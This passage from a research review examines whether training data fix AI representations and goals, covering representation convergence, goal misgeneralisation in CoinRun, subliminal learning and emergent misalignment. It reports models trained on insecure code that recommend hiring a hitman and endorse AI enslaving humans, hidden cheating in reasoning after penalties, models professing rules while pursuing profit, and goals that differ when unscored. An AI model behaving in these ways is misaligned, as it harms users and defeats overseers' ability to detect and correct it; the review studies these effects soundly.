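Huh and colleagues give a proof for an idealised case. Their learner represents each observation as a vector and learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations picked at random. When it does this as well as possible, the dot product of two vectors equals, up to a constant, the observations' pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Suppose grass appears in 10% of scenes, cows in 2% and both in 1%. By chance, they would appear together in 0.2% of scenes, so they co-occur five times as often as expected, and their pointwise mutual information is log 5, or about 1.6.

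If every event in the world corresponded to exactly one image and exactly one sentence, the images would co-occur as often as their matching sentences. A model trained on the images and a model trained on the sentences would then learn the same similarities between events. Huh and colleagues tested this with colours and found that co-occurrence in photographs and in text gave roughly the same layout, which also resembled the layout of colours in human perception.

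Even in this ideal case, the data determine only the similarities between a network's vectors. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so two networks could match perfectly on this measure even if their individual units had different functions. The same ambiguity prevents a learner from separating Gaussian sources.

Real pictures and sentences do not match one to one, and some information exists in only one form. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to photograph. They suggest that the amount of information two models' inputs share limits how much the models can agree. In line with this, longer and more detailed captions gave higher scores.

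Huh and colleagues also give three reasons why larger networks might converge on similar representations in practice. Fewer representations work for a network that must solve many tasks, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. The third reason is an inductive bias and doesn't come from the data. They include it because networks that give identical answers on their training data could still represent that data differently.

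The hypothesis therefore only partly supports Betker's view. Both give architecture a small role, but if text and photographs lead to the same representation, the particular dataset matters less too, provided it is a rich enough record of the same world.

### How much of the agreement is real

The highest score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16 out of 1, though chance was about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference. Later work has mostly tried to answer that question.

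Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger networks can score higher on similarity without being more alike. With more units per layer, chance matches raise the scores on some similarity measures. With more layers, there are more pairs of layers from which to choose the best score. To correct for both, they shuffled the captions among the images many times, recalculated the best score each time, and counted only the amount by which the original score exceeded the shuffled scores.

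Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On a widely used measure that compares all the similarities at once, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which items are close to which, but not on the distances between them.

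*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison did not separate two properties, because the measures that failed were both global and sensitive to distance. To get a global measure that ignores distance, the researchers found the shortest set of links that joins all the items in each network and counted how many links the two sets shared. This agreement survived the correction and generally increased with the models' capacity, but it weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths. The networks therefore agree more about which items are linked than about how far apart they are.

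Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, raise a more serious problem. Among only 1,024 pictures, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, and two networks can agree on them because the set contains no closer matches. With more pictures, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to cars in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption to captions about the same make. Both sets of matches are sensible, but they no longer overlap.

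| Number of image-caption pairs | Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | Overlap of single nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Even 0.008 is far above chance, which is less than one in a million here. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the measure could still detect agreement there. When Koepke and colleagues kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection as the collection grew, agreement between images and text stayed steady. Vision and language models seem to represent similar broad categories but arrange the details differently.

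Poor captions might have explained the difference, so Koepke and colleagues also used descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words and remained well below the level that vision models reached with one another. Recent language models also did not continue the original trend when the researchers ranked them on reasoning tests.

That last finding depends on the data. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compared 21 language models with a vision model and found only a weak trend on short, noisy captions. The trend was clearer on detailed, human-written captions, where alignment had a correlation of 0.66 with scores on a general-knowledge test. It held even after a language model had cut those captions to a tenth of their length, so accuracy seems to matter more than length. There was no such trend for mathematical ability, which has less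 to do with what things look like. But the comparison again used ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, so it supports coarse agreement and doesn't address the objection about detail.

*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene. Correcting for this changes which models appear to agree best with vision models, as well as the apparent effect of model size. Small differences between models in this literature therefore deserve little weight.

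There is also a philosophical objection that better scores would not remove. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures cannot determine what a representation is about. Suppose a network responds in the same way to cows and to horses seen in the dark. It may represent cows and sometimes make mistakes, or it may represent a category that includes both. Even if two networks shared this pattern exactly, that wouldn't tell us which description was right. This matters less for the question of what data determine, since "representation" here means only the relations among responses.

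### Architecture, task and training images

Agreement among networks doesn't show whether architecture, training data or training objective produced it. Several groups have used similarity to the brain to separate the effects of these factors. Huh and colleagues cite work by Conwell and colleagues in which training data played a large part in how closely networks resembled the brain. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, describe earlier research, including Conwell's, as showing that training data and objective often matter more than architecture for similarity to brains and behaviour.

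Mahner and colleagues took most of Conwell's models and added six, for a total of 162. They showed each model 22,248 photographs of objects and broke its pattern of similarities between them into 50 dimensions, such as one with high values for animals or one for a certain texture. They scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, with a ceiling of about 0.84, the typical agreement between repeated analyses of the same model.

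The dimensions that many models shared were mostly about kinds of object. People could interpret nearly all of these, but found no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions. The shared dimensions were no more important than the others to a model's overall pattern of similarities. A network can therefore have much in common with other networks and still organise much of what it represents differently.

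Mahner and colleagues' controlled comparisons are the most useful part of their study for judging Betker's claim. Among 64 models trained to classify the same labelled photographs, architecture had no significant effect on how widely shared a model's dimensions were, though the uncertainty was large enough to allow a moderate effect. They also examined 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different task. The type of task explained about 60% of the variance. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and a network trained to remove noise from images had the least. The images were identical, so the inputs alone did not determine how widely shared the dimensions were.

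Mahner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no single factor, including training data, accounts for shared dimensions across the whole collection. This is compatible with the finding about tasks, which came from a group of narrowly trained networks whose scores were all low, but it doesn't support the idea that data explain most of the differences.

Similarity to the brain can also hide differences between networks. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that they could reduce each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions with little effect on its measured similarity to human brain activity. Two networks could therefore match the brain equally well and differ in nearly all their other dimensions. *Representation Biases* shows that networks also represent some features much more strongly than others, depending partly on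 how simple or common the features are. A comparison dominated by strong features may miss weaker ones that the network also uses.

### Face units without faces

Just as experimenters kept monkeys from seeing faces, Xu and colleagues removed faces from the training data of AlexNet, a convolutional network that learns from labelled photographs. A program and two people searched its usual training set for photographs containing faces, including monkey and cartoon faces. The researchers removed these photographs and trained a new network on the remaining 662,619.

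| | Usual training | No faces |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a face as a face | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| Told 133 people apart | 65.9% | 69.3% |
| Face-selective channels in the last convolutional layer | 4 | 2 |
| Response to faces, relative to the next-best category | 3.63 | 1.29 |
| Stronger response to upright than upside-down faces | yes | no |

A channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. Five more networks trained without faces each developed one or two face-selective channels, so the result did not depend on one particular set of starting weights.

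The network was less capable without experience of faces than the scores in the first two rows suggest. Before each test, Xu and colleagues trained new final layers on labelled faces, using 250 photographs of each of the 133 people. The scores show that features learned from other objects are good enough for telling faces apart, but part of the system had to learn from faces first.

The result is closer to the monkeys' than it first appears. The monkeys' scans could easily have missed a small number of weakly selective cells. The deprived network also represented faces more like other objects than the normal network did, which resembles the monkeys' mixed responses to faces and hands.

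Xu and colleagues credit the network's face channels to its experience with other objects. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, suggest another possible source. They showed faces, scrambled faces and four other kinds of object to an untrained AlexNet with random weights. On average, about 250 of the 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces, compared with about 43 expected by chance at the threshold they used. These units also responded more strongly to new sets of faces than to other objects, and to intact faces than to scrambled ones. Their average selectivity was similar to that of 158 face cells recorded in monkeys.

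No data had shaped these face units, so they must come from the architecture and the random weights. Faces are probably not special here, because other units in the same networks responded most strongly to other objects. Among thousands of random combinations of simple features, some will happen to suit almost any category. Face units were rare in the first two layers and more common in later ones, where the network has combined features several times.

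Baek and colleagues suggest that random connections could give a young brain its first face-selective cells in the same way. That would fit the reports of such cells in macaques under six weeks old, although those monkeys had already seen faces. The suggestion also leaves it uncertain how Xu and colleagues' face channels arose. They could have formed from experience with objects, or training could have strengthened a preference that was already there by chance. Applying the same criterion to the same networks before training would help to distinguish these possibilities.

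Networks also have a counterpart to critical periods. Achille and colleagues reported in 2019 that blurring a network's images early in training, much as a cataract would, left it permanently worse at recognising objects, even after long training on sharp images. Turning the images upside down for the same period did no lasting harm. As with children who have cataract surgery, the timing of the poor input mattered, so the order of presentation (S) can affect the result even when the learner later gets good data.

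### Same answers, different insides

Suppose two programs give the correct product of any two whole numbers from 1 to 100. One multiplies the numbers, and the other looks up the answer in a table with 10,000 entries. Their answers for these numbers would be identical, but only the first program could multiply 101 by 102.

Koepke and colleagues cite several studies, including a 2025 one by Kumar and colleagues, as evidence that neural networks can also behave alike even when their internal representations differ. Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if the network handles something in disconnected pieces that another network handles as a single thing. This matters for Betker's claim, which rests on different models producing the same images. The models might produce them in different ways, and the difference might show only when someone asks for an unusual image or trains the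 models further.

Further training can reveal hidden differences between networks. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A "teacher" language model with some trait, such as a strong preference for cats, generates sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on these sequences also comes to prefer cats, although the numbers appear unrelated to cats. Cloud and colleagues found this effect only when the teacher and the student started as the same model.

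A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this could happen. Suppose its answer to a question about numbers is a + b and its preference for cats is a.

1. The teacher and the student both start at (0, 0).
2. Someone trains the teacher to have a liking for cats of 1. This changes only a, so the teacher moves to (1, 0), and its answer about numbers becomes 1.
3. The student trains only on that answer. Gradient descent changes both weights equally until they add up to 1, so the student ends at (½, ½) and has picked up half the teacher's liking for cats.

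A student that started at (0, 2) and trained on the same answer would end at (−½, 1½), with a weaker preference for cats than it had at the start. Both students have the same data and learning rule and differ only in their starting weights.

The general reason is similar. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change δ. Its outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J records how much each weight affects each output. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent towards those outputs, using squared error, its weights change by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

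δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

This can't be negative, so the student doesn't move away from the teacher, whatever the training examples are about. If the two models start from different weights, the gap between their outputs mostly reflects their different starting weights, so the argument no longer applies.

The calculation gives the direction of the step but not its size, and the effect seems to be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the effect appears with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights, and disappears when training updates all the weights. It was strongest for added matrices of intermediate size. It also depended on context, since students trained with a standard opening instruction did not show the trait when tested without that instruction. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) nevertheless found the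 effect in several models. Related traits tended to transfer together, especially early in training.

Subliminal learning partly supports people who emphasize the role of data, because it shows that a dataset can pass on more than a reader would find in it. But what it passes on depends on which model is trained on it. If the data give only the sum a + b, no amount of training on them can determine what a should be.

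### Which version of the claim survives

The claim that inputs alone determine representations fails. The 25 networks that learned different tasks from the same images are enough to refute it.

The evidence better supports the claim that inputs and objective together determine representations, at least when the data are varied and the network is large. The best evidence comes from Koepke and colleagues, who compared how six language models ordered descriptions of things within a single category, such as one breed of dog. They found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between models from different developers, so the models agreed on fine detail as well as broad categories. For vision models from different families, the corresponding agreement over all images was about 0.82.

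These networks shared much more than their data, though. The language models all learned to predict text, and nearly all such models are transformers. Their high agreement shows that this common objective and architecture give consistent results, but not that the same data would give the same result with a different objective or architecture. The claim also concerns only similarities between items. It doesn't extend to what individual units do, or to features that a network represents too weakly to affect the score.

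The most modest claim, that data explain most of the differences among current systems, remains open for representations. There is reasonable evidence that architecture explains little, but objectives, starting weights and the order of training could all contribute as well as data. Many comparisons use finished models from different developers, which differ in several of these at once. An experiment like Locatello and colleagues', but on large networks, would avoid this problem by crossing several datasets with several architectures, objectives and seeds, and measuring how much of the variation in representations each factor explains.

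## Whether training data fix an AI system's goals

Two networks can represent the same pictures as similar and still respond to them differently, so comparing their internal representations won't show what either would do with a new opportunity. Researchers have to test how trained systems behave in situations that differ from their training.

### What counts as a goal

A system's goal here means whatever it keeps bringing about when circumstances change. Suppose a dog walks every evening to the corner of the kitchen where its food bowl sits. It may be after the food, or it may only have a habit of walking there. If someone moves the bowl and the dog goes to the new place, food was the goal. This definition doesn't require plans or feelings, so it can apply to a network as well as a dog.

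Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a calculation. They record the path τ that a system takes and compare two explanations of it. Either the system is an agent seeking some reward R, or it is a "device" that follows some fixed rule d with no aim:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is how plausible each reward or rule was before anyone saw the path. If p_agent is larger, the system counts as goal-directed, and its likely goals are the rewards that best explain the path. In a small grid world, one program kept heading for the square where the target used to be, and the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that it was an agent. The probability was about 7% for another program, which had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved.

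The first program is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new circumstances but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. This can happen even when the reward is exactly what the designers wanted. The theorems on reward ambiguity show that many rewards fit the same behaviour, so saying "its goal is to go right" means only that this goal explains the behaviour better than the alternatives considered.

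### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards it earns. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

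On these levels, "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same place at the same moment and earn the same 10 points. *CoinRun* (2023) states this as R = R′ on every training level, where R is the reward for the coin and R′ the reward for reaching the right. The scores therefore give neither goal an advantage, however many such levels the agent plays. The goals lead to different behaviour only when the coin is elsewhere, such as on a ledge halfway along. An agent that wants the coin then earns 10 points, while one that wants to go right earns none unless it happens to touch the coin on its way.

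When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the trained agent dodged enemies skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* reports that a standard trained agent did only 3.63% better than a program that moved right while jumping at random, and that this advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

CoinRun's training data included the correct rewards as well as the images, so it is a counterexample to the claim that inputs and objective together always determine what a system pursues. In an animal, innate rewards for other things might have helped determine what it pursued, but this agent's only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. The agents behaved the same way across several random seeds, so something about the learning method must have favoured moving right.

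Even within one agent, the same experience produced two different results. The training method's "actor", which chooses the moves, learned to go right, while its "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come, learned to value the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the actor carried on through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, although the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall.

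Training can leave a goal's appearance ambiguous, as well as its position. In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, so either the colour or the shape could have been what mattered. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

The two goals don't have to match perfectly during training either. Another agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where picking up every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

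In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it in the test, and a higher percentage worked better still. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level later pursued coins anywhere. Varying the training helped less in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in an increasingly large area around the corner, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

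### How a simpler goal can win

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that this problem is general. Two networks can match on their training data and differ on unfamiliar inputs, like the program that multiplies and the one that looks up its answers in a table. Testing them on more familiar examples won't reveal the difference. Developers shape AI systems mostly by choosing their training data, and this choice affects the internal computation only indirectly.

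Under the scoring rule from singular learning theory, n × error + complexity × log n, more training data of the same kind can make a learner more confident of the wrong goal. Suppose "go right" and "get the coin" both fit every level perfectly, but the complexity of "go right" is lower by 10. The error terms are equal, so "go right" leads by 10 × log n, which is 69 points after 1,000 levels and 138 after a million.

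Now suppose the coin is somewhere else in 2% of levels, and "go right" has an error of 1 on each of those. This raises its average error to 0.02, but "get the coin" overtakes "go right" only after about 4,200 levels. These numbers are invented. The result fits the direction of Langosco and colleagues' findings, but the rule describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and their agents learned by reinforcement.

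Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about simple solutions of this kind because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. A shortcut that gives acceptable answers on most training examples might be far simpler than the values themselves.

A bias towards simplicity can also help, depending on which solution is simple. In one experiment, small transformers learning a statistical task first approached a simple solution that worked on new problems, and only later settled on a more complex one that relied on memorising the training problems.

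Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be able to continue to rely on trial and error, as they mostly have so far. They reply that engineers also built steam engines by tinkering, until higher pressures caused accidents and made a theory of heat necessary. The comparison explains why they want a theory, but it isn't evidence that AI systems will fail in the same way.

### Narrow training with broad effects

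Language models provide striking evidence that data can shape a system's general disposition. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. The dataset paired 6,000 requests for programming help with answers for the model to imitate, each consisting of code with an undisclosed security flaw.

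The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. The eight questions exaggerate how common it was. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

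In a control experiment, the training answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Training on this data did not cause similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues think that both the content of the answers and the intent they seemed to imply affected the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gives a simpler example of how context changes what a model learns from an answer. It first taught a model to reply in capital letters when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". It then trained the model on Spanish replies in capital letters, each preceded by the Alice instruction. Under a neutral instruction, the model became more likely to write Spanish without the capitals. The Alice instruction already accounted for the capitals, so there was presumably less pressure to learn them as a general habit.

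Training text about AI can matter too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), varying only the text about AI. In two versions, about 1% of the text was invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other. They then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two options, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

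| Text about AI in the training data | Dilemmas covered by the invented documents | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last row is impressive because the improvement extended to dilemmas that the documents had not covered. The evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse is weaker. Adding such stories made no difference on the uncovered dilemmas, where guessing would give 50%. After all four models had received the same further training, the one with the added bad examples chose misaligned options less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The benefit of the good examples lasted. When the models were also told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose misaligned options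 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

Choosing between two written options is only loosely related to having a goal, since nobody watched what these models did over time as their circumstances changed. The results still show that a small part of a large dataset can have a big influence. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini, a larger model, seem to come from pretraining and from imitating example answers rather than from later stages like reinforcement learning. They warn that this may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

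### The same data with different results

The effect of fine-tuning on Betley and colleagues' insecure code depended on the model, as in subliminal learning, so the data alone did not fix a model's disposition. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on the code, using two random seeds for each, and compared each result with the same model trained on secure code. They replicated the misalignment in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three others did with just one.

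The open models were also pretrained on different text, so comparing them doesn't hold all the data fixed, whereas comparing two seeds of one model does. With one seed, misalignment in Llama-3.1-70B increased by 0.99 on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. With the other, it increased by 2.06, which was significant. With only two runs, it's hard to say how much of that difference is repeatable.

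The length of training also mattered. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill after 8 of its 40 training steps, before any significant misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore recommend stopping training early. Betley and colleagues are more doubtful about this. In their runs on a smaller model, misalignment began to diverge around step 40 from that of models trained on secure code, but the insecure-coding skill was still improving, so stopping then would have left some of it unlearned.

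Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a more deliberate way to get a different disposition from the same data. Researchers first look inside the model for directions in its activity that correspond to unwanted concepts. If h is the activity at some layer and v is a vector of length 1 in one of these directions, they replace h during fine-tuning with

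h − (h · v)v

which removes the part of h that lies along v. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). Training can no longer reduce the error by making use of that concept, so it has to fit the examples some other way. Afterwards, the researchers switch the removal off and use the model normally.

Schreiber and Goldstein report that this method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models tested. The training examples and target answers were unchanged, so the same dataset was compatible with at least two quite different dispositions. The method is laborious because people have to interpret the directions in each model, and it is unclear how well it would scale to larger models.

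Changing how training counts errors also changes what a model learns from the same conversations. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) used instructions like those in the Alice experiment to stop models from acquiring bad traits. The instructions suppressed accompanying traits more strongly when the model had to predict every word of the conversation than when only its own answers counted. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty that reached the model's written reasoning raised the share of cheating it didn't mention from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't reach the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

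Random seeds have less effect on how models handle ordinary text. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of small language models, with up to 410 million weights, and found that training was highly consistent apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models trained with different seeds disagreed about the next word. Their predictions became less alike early in training, and only the larger models' predictions later became more alike again. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words like "the" than on rare words.

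Seeds can matter much more on unfamiliar inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the examples, did not affect accuracy on the kind of data the models had trained on. But it often changed accuracy on other kinds of data by at least 10%, and in extreme cases by more than 90%. Two models can therefore agree on almost all inputs of the kind they trained on and still disagree in the unusual situations that are supposed to reveal a goal.

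### Would broader data remove the ambiguity?

One objection is that CoinRun is too simple to generalize from. Its agents were trained only on one narrow game, and moving the coin in a few training levels was enough to correct most of them. A language model is trained on text about coins, games and what people want, so it might infer the intended goal even from ambiguous examples.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in a language-model version of the coin problem. Their models chose one of five ships for a trading run. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the models read invented documents about dispatchers who either followed a charter of rules or maximised profit. Fine-tuning then gave every model 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. The researchers tested the models on cases where the charter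 and profit conflicted, and repeated the experiment with 2% of the examples changed to favour the opposite motive.

| Motive in the documents | Worked examples | Choices that matched the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | all ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favoured profit | 13% |
| Profit | all ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favoured the charter | 46% |

The two ambiguous rows support the reply. The worked examples couldn't distinguish the motives, but the earlier documents did, so broader data can settle what narrow data leave open. The other rows show that this effect was fragile, because 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. A few careless examples can apparently undo a right goal as easily as a few unambiguous ones can correct a wrong goal, as happened in CoinRun.

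Talking to the models would not have revealed the change. The charter-trained model that had switched to pursuing profit still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed it.

Describing a rule also had less effect than demonstrating it. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared in the documents but never in the worked examples. Even when every worked example favoured the charter, reading the documents raised compliance with these two rules only from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The benefit shrank further when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents that demonstrated the two rules with ones that only described them.

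The training method also mattered. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned an ambiguous task by imitating worked examples. When it learned the same task from rewards, without writing out any reasoning, the documents raised charter-following by only 8 points, and the model came to favor profit. Baines and colleagues caution that they reconstructed these methods from public information, and that leading AI companies may use better versions.

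Broader data can probably remove an ambiguity that a developer has noticed and can build examples for, but ambiguities nobody has noticed are much harder to remove. The CoinRun researchers knew that the coin's position was the problem, but someone training a general assistant has to guess which of many regularities the model might be following. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common, which could at least make that guesswork less haphazard.

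Some goals differ only in situations that are hard to include in training. "Get the coin" and "get the coin when someone is keeping score" produce the same behaviour on every scored level, and reinforcement learning needs a score. A developer could secretly score levels that appear unscored, but this works only if the agent can't tell them from levels that really are unscored.
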